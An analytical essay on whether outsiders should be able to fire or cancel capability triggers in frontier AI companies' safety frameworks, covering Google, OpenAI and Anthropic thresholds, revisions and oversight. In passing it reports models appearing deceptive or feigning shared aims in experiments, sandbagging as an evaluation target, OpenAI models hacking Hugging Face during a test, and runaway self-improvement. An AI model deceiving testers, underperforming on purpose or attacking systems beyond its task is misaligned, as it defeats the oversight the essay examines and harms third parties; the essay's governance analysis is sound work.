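# Independent checks on automatic capability triggers in AI safety frameworks

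## How a capability trigger works and where an outside check could act

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which an AI company states which dangerous abilities it will look for in its most advanced models and what it will do if it finds them. Typical examples are the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon or to automate cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. METR, an American nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, proposed the idea in 2023. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve had set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add safeguards or stop. Eight had set conditions for halting the development of a model. These promises,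 often called if-then commitments, were initially voluntary, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

The company that promises safeguards also runs most of the tests that show whether they are required, and those tests can miss what a model can do. People therefore disagree about whether somebody outside the company, or a measurement it does not control, should be able to trigger the safeguards when the company's own results indicate they are not needed. They also disagree about whether an outsider should be able to hold the safeguards back. Where such a check could act depends on how the trigger works, which is less automatic than the name suggests.

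### The four parts of a trigger

A trigger is the rule that ties a test result or a formal decision to a required consequence. It starts from a written threshold. Since nobody can observe the threshold directly, an indicator, such as a test score or some other measurement, stands in for it. The determination is the formal decision that a model has or has not reached the threshold, and the consequence comes after it.

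Some thresholds are simpler to apply. The European Union's AI Act puts stricter duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), which a developer can roughly count. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains that computing power, though easy to measure, is a poor guide to danger. Ideally, thresholds would be based on an estimate of the risk itself, such as the added chance that criminals use a model to do a given amount of damage, but such estimates are still highly unreliable. Capability tracks danger better than computing power does and can be assessed more reliably than risk, so the paper recommends that companies rely mainly on capability for now. Somebody then has to judge whether a model has the ability that a threshold describes.

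Google's cyber threshold shows how much judgment that takes. In early 2025, a model reached Cyber Uplift 1, one of Google DeepMind's "critical capability levels", if it could help enough with high-impact cyberattacks to cut their cost to a tenth or less. Measuring that directly would require watching real attackers work with and without the model. Google instead used a substitute test, described in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its technical report on that model family. Its researchers took 48 hacking challenges from an outside vendor and matched them to four skills needed in real attacks: reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. In each challenge, the model has to break into a simulated server and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 30 to 50 attempts at each challenge, which counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. It solved 7 of the 8 easy challenges,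 14 of the 28 medium ones and 6 of the 12 hard ones, which Google rates at the level of an experienced professional.

Those scores set off an alert. Google sets an "alert threshold" below each critical level, low enough that, if a model stays under it, no model is likely to reach the critical level before the next regular round of tests. This works only if capability grows fairly smoothly from one model to the next, an assumption Google acknowledges. Google published the scores but not the score that triggers the cyber alert, so outsiders cannot apply the rule themselves to check the result.

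Google determined that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached Cyber Uplift 1 because the model still struggled with many of the hard challenges, which are the most like real attacks. That may well have been right, but no formula turns a score of 6 out of 12 on those challenges into a statement about the cost of attacks, so Google's experts had to decide that half was too little. The result therefore led to the milder consequence of an alert, a response plan under which Google tested cyber ability more often and sped up its work on safeguards. No model reached the critical level in the additional tests.

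Outsiders could not contest any of this when the model came out. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without the safety report that normally comes with a new model. By mid-June the alert was public, and Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) were citing it in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* as a reason for independent oversight.

In Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025), the new model solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges used for the same trigger. That left the old indicator close to saturation, the point at which models score so high that a test no longer separates them. Google had meanwhile added a second set of 13 challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved none of those from start to finish. Google again found that the model had met the alert but not the critical level. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same result, according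 to the model card that ConductAtlas reproduces.

In between, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, had changed the threshold. It dropped the tenfold cost reduction and defined the cyber level as enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". There is a fair argument for this, since the framework is meant to prevent harm and cost is only a step on the way. But the change also removed the only number in the definition that an outsider could have checked against the evidence.

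A change of this kind can turn off an alert. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had triggered the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gemini 3 Pro did better than that model on a test of laboratory cloning and showed no significant change on a test of virology troubleshooting, yet Google found that it did not reach the alert under the updated framework. Google described this framework as better calibrated to real-world harm, and kept the safeguards on as a precaution. Nothing suggests bad faith, but Google had written the threshold, chosen the indicator, decided whether the alert was reached, and then revised the framework that defined the alert.

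### Who makes the determination

Once a developer determines that a model has crossed a capability threshold, the consequence can follow almost automatically. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, pairs each of its thresholds with a set level of deployment safeguards and a set level of security, and must achieve both before a model reaches the threshold. The determination itself is never automatic. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, lists how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold as an open question.

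Google published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on April 17, 2026, and it was still the newest version on Google DeepMind's list in late July. Under this version, a model that has reached a critical level goes into general release only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. Google does not identify that function, but it describes the governance structure as internal. The evidence can include outside evaluations and monitoring after release "as appropriate", and Google consults external experts "as needed". No clause allows anyone outside the company to reverse that decision.

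The consequence is also open to judgement. Google may treat its existing security as adequate if it matches what other developers apply to similar models, and it may count the weak safeguards on a rival's public model as a reason why its own release adds little risk. Under version 3.0, if a model had set off an alert but was still far from the critical level, the response plan could include additional ways of assessing it. Under version 3.1, the plan can include updating the alert threshold, so long as Google judges the risk acceptable, which makes the alert more a prompt for discussion than an automatic trigger. In 2025 Google described its alerts as "significantly below" the critical levels, but the glossary of version 3.1 describes them as "marginally earlier".

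Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which METR quotes, has two levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group approves the descriptions of how harm could occur. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, an unreleased model. It cited internal evaluations from the preceding days "in addition to expert assessments", and said it had reached its conclusion the night before. The trigger therefore took effect because people at the company had reviewed results and made a judgment.

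Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which was current when METR made its comparison, paired each capability threshold with required safeguards. Version 3.0 replaced it in February 2026. The *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2025) states that Anthropic itself determined, under the older version, that Claude Opus 4 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research. The document is an early example of a risk report, a company's written argument about how much risk its models pose. Anthropic asked an internal team and METR to review the report and published both reviews with it. The determination stayed with Anthropic, and METR's review was a pilot of "a potential future accountability process".

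Each company has decided for itself whether a model reached a trigger, mostly on its own evidence, with outsiders consulted or invited to comment. The clearest documented case of a reversal is again Google's. Google at first could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the critical level for weapons of mass destruction. After further analysis, Google itself concluded that the model had not.

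"Cannot rule out" is a third verdict between yes and no. Google gives a model this verdict when the evidence does not exclude the possibility that it has reached a capability level, and then applies safeguards accordingly. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google could not rule out various thresholds for that model, the company's newest as of October 2026. The verdict is cautious because doubt counts in favour of safeguards. But somebody still has to decide how much doubt is enough, and two careful people with the same test scores could disagree.

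### Sensors and assessors

Proposals for "independent checks" often treat independent sensors and independent assessors as the same thing. An independent sensor is a source of evidence that shares no tests, data or staff with the company's own evaluation. An independent assessor is an outside person or body that weighs the evidence and reaches its own conclusion.

Incident reports can serve as sensors. If criminals use a model to carry out an attack that its test scores suggested it couldn't manage, the attack is evidence of the ability, however well the company designed its tests. Usage data can show the same thing earlier, but the company holds the logs, and outsiders see only what it shares. Benchmarks from outside are less independent than they look. The 48 challenges in Google's cyber test came from a vendor, but Google ran them with its own software around the model and its own limit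 on attempts. Google therefore controlled the elicitation, which is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. If that work falls short, the test will miss the ability no matter who wrote it.

An outside experiment comes closer to an independent check. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google considered early results from a randomized trial in which Panoplia Laboratories compared novices doing laboratory work with the help of AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, against novices who had only the internet. The trial measured whether a model's advice leads to results in the lab, which no question-and-answer test can measure. However, the Frontier Model Forum coordinated and partly funded the trial, and Newman and colleagues argue against simply calling industry-wide initiatives independent when the leading developers provide nearly all their funding.

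Governments also run tests. The UK AI Security Institute has evaluated frontier models since November 2023. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute reports that models complete apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Because the institute runs its own tests on many developers' models, its results over time provide an independent comparison for a company's scores. Apollo Research, a British organisation, tests more narrowly for whether models deceive their overseers or pursue hidden goals.

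One organisation can be both sensor and assessor. METR runs its own tests, and it acted as an assessor when it reviewed Anthropic's report. The distinction still matters when designing a check, because an assessor that reads only the company's results will tend to miss the same cases the company misses, in which the dangerous ability is present but the trigger doesn't fire. If there is a sensor but no assessor, contrary results can accumulate without anyone being responsible for drawing a conclusion from them.

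### What a check may be allowed to do

The weakest power an outside checker can have is to measure. Google's outside testers had this power for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They devised their own methods and wrote their own reports, and Google's experts then rated the severity of the findings and noted whether any crossed a critical level. A checker may also have the right to publish a disagreement, which does not change the company's determination but obliges the company to defend it in public. The power to force a reconsideration is stronger still, because the company must answer the new evidence, even if it reaches the same conclusion. Google has an internal version of this power, since any material update to a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use) goes back to the governance function for review.

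A framework can also allow an override, in which someone other than the normal decision-maker fires a trigger or holds it back against the standing result. It can grant either power without the other, and the two have opposite effects on errors. If an outside body can only fire the trigger, safeguards apply when either the company or the outside body finds that a model has reached the threshold. A dangerous model then goes without safeguards only if both miss it, but a false alarm from either is enough to delay a harmless one. If the outside body can only hold the trigger back, safeguards apply only when both find that the model has reached the threshold, which means fewer false alarms but more misses. If the outside body has both powers, its view prevails whenever the two disagree, so the company's determination is in effect advice.

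A company with a product waiting for release has a strong incentive to pressure an outside body that can cancel a trigger. It has less incentive to pressure a body that can only fire one. The company would still benefit if that body did not fire the trigger, but the body could never release a model that the company's own tests have stopped.

Companies can already hold back a trigger, as the Deep Think case shows. Giving an outsider the same power would change things only where a company has bound itself to a rule that it cannot relax alone. Outsiders lack the power to fire a trigger, and how much that power would burden a company depends on which trigger they could fire. If an outsider fired an alert like the one Gemini 2.5 Pro set off, the company would have to do some extra testing and start work on safeguards earlier. Firing the trigger for the critical level could delay a launch.

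An outside check could also act much earlier, on the wording of the threshold. Newman and colleagues want governments, universities and civil society groups to help set the thresholds as well as verify them. On that view, an assessor who only helps determine whether a model has reached a threshold comes in late, because the company has already decided what counts as reaching it.

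## The case for fixed triggers that nobody can override

The strictest position is that nobody should be able to override a trigger. A company decides in advance what it will do when a model reaches a given level of ability, and then does it even if its executives have since changed their minds. People who take this view trust a promise made beforehand more than a judgement made under pressure.

### If-then commitments and tripwires

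Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on its 2023 proposal for company frameworks. He explained the thinking behind it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank. He calls the capability that triggers an if-then commitment a tripwire, which is much the same as a capability threshold.

His main example is a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model crosses the tripwire if its advice could give this person a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.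 A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it.

People who disagree about how soon such a model will arrive can still agree on the rule. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a talk he gave as METR's policy director, Chris Painter (2025) points out that those who think the danger is remote or imaginary should have no objection, because if they are right, the rule never requires anything.

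The rule also sets what a company must build and by when. In Painter's experience, companies that adopt such a policy hire more people for security and safety, because managers realise that unfinished work in these areas could one day delay a new model. He helps companies write these policies, and this is his impression rather than a measurement. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), written after he joined Anthropic, Karnofsky credits the company's policy with making its models harder to jailbreak (trick into answering dangerous requests). The work needed help from busy people in many departments, and he believes Anthropic would not have got as far without something very like the policy.

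A clear rule also lets outsiders see when a company has broken it. The early frameworks were too vague for this. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Karnofsky cites phrases such as OpenAI's "meaningfully improved assistance" and warns that vague tripwires will leave a lot of room for interpretation once models pass the easy tests. He proposes pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest test of the ability that anyone could run within a year or so. For the weapons tripwire, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous ability, but nobody would have a practical way to find out. Karnofsky says the developer should then arguably assume there is a strong possibility that the model has the ability, and act accordingly. This is close to an automatic trigger,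 because the response would depend mostly on the test result and little on judgement.

### The commitment problem

The argument for removing discretion depends on when the decision falls. It has four premises:

1. Stopping costs a company most when a model reaches the threshold. By then the company has paid for the training, customers are waiting, and competitors may be close to the same ability.
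2. The evidence at that point is rarely conclusive, so people who want to continue can find a respectable reason to do so.
3. The company feels the cost of stopping at once, whereas the harm from continuing is uncertain, comes later and falls mostly on other people.
4. The company can change its own promise.

A company that may reconsider its promise to halt when a model reaches the threshold will therefore tend to continue, even if everyone involved is sincere. Staff can foresee this, so the promise weakens long before any model gets there. A security team will not get many resources by pointing to a halt that nobody expects.

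Anthropic's experience supports the second premise. In May 2025 the company switched on ASL-3, its stronger set of safeguards, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He calls the gap between these findings a "grey zone" and expects companies to spend a long time in it. A company in that position can defend either switching on the stronger safeguards or holding off.

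The third premise is the easiest to dispute, because a catastrophe would ruin the company that caused it, and its employees would live with the consequences like everyone else. But the argument requires only that people feel the two losses unequally when they decide. Karnofsky, who rejects rigid commitments, grants that the worry that flexible policies "leave more room for motivated reasoning" is fair, though limited.

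### How companies have loosened their own triggers

The rules that Karnofsky and METR proposed allowed exceptions. METR's original post suggested that a developer might continue past its own limits if it believed the risks from other developers were unacceptably high and it had exhausted every other way of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using this exception and that its work was no longer safe. Few companies would make that admission lightly, and supporters of fixed triggers can at least respect an exception that is so embarrassing to use.

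OpenAI adopted a more comfortable exit in April 2025. Under its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the risks are different, tell the public about the adjustment, judge that the looser rules would not add meaningfully to the danger of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the other developer's. OpenAI presents this as a response to shifts among frontier developers. The reasoning behind the third condition seems to be that once a dangerous system is available, a second one adds little danger.

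OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions, and it never has to say that its work has become unsafe. Critics objected to the clause the same month (Fortune, 2025). The clause permits OpenAI to loosen its safeguards, which shows that it wanted that option but not that it has used it.

Anthropic changed its promise to pause training. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, turned the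 strictest standards into recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic added that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic still promises, in an appendix, to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defined for now as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

- Anthropic has such a model, or will imminently, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop" one. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
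- Anthropic has "strong evidence" that all competitors who have such a model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, when a developer would lose the most by stopping. Anthropic has also changed which way doubt counts. Since 2024 it had required a positive case that a model was far enough from a threshold, so doubt about the model was a reason to apply safeguards. The new duty to delay depends on clear or strong evidence about competitors, so doubt about them tends to favour going ahead. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies, and says it will then use its best judgement.

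Its main reason for the change is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every developer does, and if a careful one stops while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research. This argument is serious, though it would also be very convenient for a company under commercial pressure. Supporters of the strict view have no answer to it that a single company could carry out alone.

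Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds a practical reason. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the next thresholds within two years. People generally understood those thresholds to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers, and he saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without a pause, perhaps of years, or something close to it. The company therefore dropped the promise as the time to keep it approached, which is what the commitment problem predicts. Karnofsky attributes the change to design flaws he had found in the policy and had been pushing to fix for about a year. That also fits the timing, since a company that has come to see a promise as a mistake will want to change it before it has to keep it, so this one case can't show which explanation is right.

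The two sides also disagree about what Anthropic had promised. Karnofsky notes that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if others made no similar commitments, though he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving a stronger impression. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy tied the company to the mast. Another objection in the comments was that nobody has committed to a pause "if you can simply change the commitment any time". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz also treats the rewrite as a matter of trust. The critics are right that Anthropic can change the policy at any time. Version 3.0 lets the board approve a change that takes effect on the day Anthropic publishes it, so outsiders may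 get no warning.

### Retroactive commitments as a test for drift

A company can also loosen its triggers in small steps, each with a plausible reason. A proposal for retroactive if-then commitments is meant to expose this. Developers would work out what they would have promised several years ago, then act as though they had promised it. Somebody writing in 2020 might well have called for a pause if a model appeared deceptive or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things in experiments, and development has continued. Developers would have to explain whether they have learned that this behaviour is less dangerous than it sounded or have let their standards slip. Under the proposal, they should also hold back in borderline cases, when a system looks potentially dangerous but has not been proven to meet the old condition.

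The weakness is that nobody wrote these promises. A critic who knows what today's models can do can easily imagine a past promise that those models would have broken, and a company can just as easily imagine one that it has kept.

Anthropic has been unusually open about the changes to its safety policy. The 2023 version treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this trigger into a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing and faster preparation, because it no longer believed that the ability, at the level first described, called for those safeguards. The same revision dropped tests fixed in advance and a required sixfold safety margin, and extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. Anthropic said that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, that the science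 could not support an exact margin, and that the shorter interval left too little time to improve the tests.

In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security that ASL-3 required. The standard had exempted only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it had to protect against, and Anthropic extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders. It argued that the weapons risk came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, which a jailbreak enables more easily than a theft does. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it when the requirement was about to apply or had just begun to. Anthropic has also made the framework stricter in places, by adding thresholds for AI research and for helping state weapons programmes. A retroactive test would apply the 2023 wording to the current model, and Anthropic would have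 to justify every change since then again, all together.

### Problems with a fixed rule

A fixed rule depends on an indicator, which can miss a dangerous ability or falsely signal one. Indicators can also become outdated as models improve. Painter describes METR's effort to build AI research tasks that would take a skilled person eight hours. Models at the time already did about as well as people did in the first two hours, and he expected them to catch up soon. A rule tied to one of these tests would have needed rewriting before long. Painter suggests that future triggers might have to use other evidence, such as incident reports or how much people use a model for research.

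Karnofsky expected companies to rewrite their if-then commitments constantly, so it would not be sensible to make the early versions irrevocable. In 2024 he described work on these commitments as "experimenting and prototyping", and in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) he compared them to a "minimum viable product", the rough first version that a software company releases to learn from. He also suggested that critics pay attention to how often companies revise their frameworks.

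Supporters of the strict view can answer this objection by limiting when a rule may change while still allowing its wording to improve. A company could revise its thresholds freely for future models but apply the old ones to any model already in training, or it could announce each change months before it took effect. Either arrangement would let the company learn from experience without letting it relax a trigger that was about to fire. The drawback is that neither would help if a threshold turned out to be badly wrong for the current model.

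Rigid promises can also distort a company's work. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic's focus on stopping the theft of model weights may have drawn effort away from ordinary security, which protects against many more threats. He concludes that a promise works best when it sets an ambitious but achievable target. He hopes that public goals with no threat of delay will motivate staff just as well, but calls this an open question. The jailbreak work, his best example of success, was done under the older policy, so it doesn't show that softer goals would work as well.

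A harder problem is that even when the consequence of reaching a threshold is fixed, someone still has to decide whether a model has reached it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, gives this as the second justification for Anthropic's rewrite. Reaching a higher threshold would have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached it. This incentive grows as the consequence becomes harsher and more certain. Anthropic softened the consequence, and Karnofsky expects that this will make it easier for staff to be honest about risk. But the same evidence supports the opposite remedy of keeping the consequence and giving somebody else a say in whether a model has reached the threshold.

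One company's promise cannot bind its competitors. Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and that the framework would eventually need regulation and probably international coordination. A fixed trigger is therefore most convincing as a law that binds every developer at once, which would largely remove the excuse that others are not stopping.

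### Which overrides the view can accept

An override that cancels a trigger defeats the purpose of a fixed rule, whoever holds it. If executives hold it, the commitment problem is the same as it would be without the rule. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, "the ultimate determination" on both the risk assessment and the plans that depend on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the board's members, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers already pose. An outsider with the power to cancel a trigger would lose less than the company when it takes effect, but would still face pressure from the company.

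A fire-only override does not have this defect. The company still cannot get out of its commitment, and an outsider can act if the company fails to declare that a model has reached a threshold. Someone who wants fixed triggers therefore has good reason to want a fire-only override as well. The override makes the rule less predictable, since a company can prepare for a published test more easily than for another person's judgement. Requiring the outsider to apply the published threshold and give reasons would limit this problem.

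If nobody may cancel a trigger, even when it is a false alarm, the rule must also state in advance what will end it, such as finished safeguards or a particular set of further tests. Under such a rule, Google would have had to specify beforehand what further analysis would be enough to clear Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

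## The case for letting an independent body fire the trigger

Even a rule that nobody can cancel does nothing until somebody declares that a model has reached the threshold. Many critics want an outside body to share that power with the company or take it over.

A disagreement over such a declaration arose in July 2026, after OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Several AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the attack appeared to put the models at OpenAI's Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to pause development. In August OpenAI wrote that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High, the level below.

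The experts may have been wrong. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. One break-in doesn't clearly meet either description. But OpenAI made the decision, and it would have had to pause if it had agreed with the experts.

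### Why the company should not decide alone

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, uses test results and "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Senior management can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI brings in outside testers if it thinks a model warrants deeper testing. The group may also ask for independent opinions, which become one part of the evidence.

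The people who decide therefore all belong to a company that gains if the model is below the threshold. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure on safety teams to narrow their checks or approve a model early so that it can launch on time. It also cites the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose maker did much of its own safety certification, as a case in which commercial pressure overrode safety concerns.

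A company with a conflict of interest can still decline to clear its own models. OpenAI made its doubts about Astra public in August 2026 and paused the work on it that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named it the company's first model at the Critical cyber level. The argument for an outside decision requires only that companies tend to decide close calls in their own favor.

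A second reason is that another team, using other methods, can notice what the first team missed. Brundage and colleagues add that people in a close-knit group tend to keep their doubts to themselves. They also report that British and American government testers found safety problems in new models before release and that the developers then fixed them. However, fixing a flaw that everyone recognises is easier than agreeing that a model has reached a threshold.

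Some critics would object to a company deciding alone even if it were unbiased and its tests were excellent. The people who would suffer from an AI-assisted attack never agreed to the level of risk the company finds acceptable. Newman and colleagues compare AI with food and medicine, where governments do not let manufacturers be the only judges of safety. They also cite a survey in which AI experts rated thresholds for intolerable risk among the best ways to reduce the largest risks from general-purpose AI. Some of those experts commented that the thresholds might work only if legitimate third parties identified them.

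These reasons support different kinds of outside body. Anyone without a stake in the release would reduce the conflict of interest, but only a laboratory with its own tests could provide a second method. Public legitimacy requires some kind of public mandate, which a private nonprofit such as METR does not have, however good its measurements.

### OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement

The most detailed argument for taking a particular decision away from a company is a 2026 post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* concerns the Critical threshold for models that speed up AI research. OpenAI worries that research could accelerate until new abilities and risks appeared faster than its staff could identify and control them.

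Under the 2025 framework, a model crosses this threshold if it meets either of two indicators. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a model that "sustainably for several months" produces a generational improvement, such as from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

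According to the post, both indicators would fire too late. Once a model does research better than the best humans, little time is left to act on the warning. For the lagging indicator, the post assumes that "several months" means six and that research speeds up to five times the 2024 pace and stays there. On those assumptions, roughly three years' worth of progress would accumulate before the trigger fired.

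Six months at five times the normal pace is 30 months of progress, half a year short of three years. The other half-year would have to come from the period when research was still speeding up, which is plausible, but the post gives no figures for it. If "several" meant three months, the result would be 15 months. In OpenAI's own example, which conveys the scale better, a fivefold acceleration might shorten a generation to four weeks, so six months at that pace would allow about six steps as large as the one from o1 to o3. The author also expects research to keep accelerating, to ten or twenty times the normal pace, and six months at ten times would be five years of progress.

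The framework is somewhat more cautious than this suggests, because it also requires extra safeguards during the development of any model that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical. A model reaches the level below Critical, called High, when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. But High requires only stronger security, and it is again OpenAI that forecasts whether a model will become Critical.

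The post also objects that nobody could tell whether the lagging indicator had fired, and this is harder to answer. OpenAI does not define a generational improvement or explain how to compare one release with another. To show how uncertain such measurements are, the post cites an estimate by Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, of how quickly the first stage of training becomes more efficient. The estimate's 95 percent confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, about a threefold range. Progress from later stages of training, which produced many of the recent gains, is even harder to measure. The post concludes that a fivefold acceleration might already be within the uncertainty. That goes a little too far on the Epoch figure alone, since a fivefold change is larger than a threefold range. But it would be very hard to tell a fivefold acceleration from a threefold one, and OpenAI's obligation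 to halt depends on the difference.

OpenAI publishes some measurements of its own. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. That figure measures how much work the agents did, so research could have sped up by more or less than a factor of three. OpenAI also announced that, by its own metrics, it had built an "automated research intern", and that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. An automated researcher would choose its own research questions and need less supervision, which brings it close to the leading indicator. OpenAI is therefore working toward a capability that may oblige it to halt, and it will decide for itself whether it has reached that capability.

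Outsiders had little part in checking this ability. According to the post, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, its published report on the model's testing, named outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests), but none for self-improvement. The wording of the threshold may change, since OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A clearer definition would answer part of the criticism, but OpenAI would still apply it.

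### A halt at a two-month time horizon

The post proposes replacing the two indicators with a numerical threshold. Development would halt when an independent body judged that METR's 50 percent time horizon had passed two months. Two months is the author's guess at how long a good researcher needs, without AI, to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, would accept. The author admits that the figure is somewhat arbitrary and perhaps too permissive, but cares more about having a concrete commitment in advance.

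A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by the time a skilled person would need. METR times people on a set of tasks, has the model attempt them, and estimates the length at which the model's success rate falls to half. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

As a trigger, this metric has clear advantages over OpenAI's wording. It is a number, an organisation outside the company measures it, and the same scale applies to every developer. But it is only an indicator of how much a model speeds up research. A model could complete long tasks without speeding up research much if something else, such as waiting for computing power, were slowing the research down.

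The post estimates that the horizon doubles about every three and a half months, leaving "roughly, hopefully, two years to prepare". This seems too long. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Getting from 16 hours to two months of full-time work, about 340 hours, takes between four and five doublings, or about 15 months at the post's rate. The result is close to two years only if a month counts as all of its roughly 730 hours, but the horizon is based on human working time.

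METR considers time-horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and the proposed two-month trigger is about twenty times that limit. METR also described its June 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. An independent body that tried to apply the two-month rule today would have no reliable measurement to use.

Longer tasks would help, but METR would need skilled people to spend weeks or months on each one. If a person took two months to finish a single task, the horizon would grow by about half in that time at the post's rate. Lowering the trigger to 16 hours, which METR can still measure, would mean an immediate halt, because at least one model has already reached that level. Somebody could instead extrapolate from the trend, but the company and the outside body might then disagree about what the trend is.

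The case for having someone other than OpenAI make the determination therefore doesn't depend on the number, which is unusable for now. The post calls for this because the company has a commercial interest in continuing development. Without a usable number, more depends on who interprets the remaining evidence.

### What an outside body would need to see

*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and GovAI, describes how an outsider could get enough information to make such a judgement. It calls for independent experts to verify companies' safety claims and assess their practices, with deep and secure access to non-public information. Auditors would examine the whole company, because a check on the best-known product can miss a riskier model that only employees use. This matters especially for self-improvement, since a model can speed up a company's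 research without going on sale.

The proposal distinguishes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

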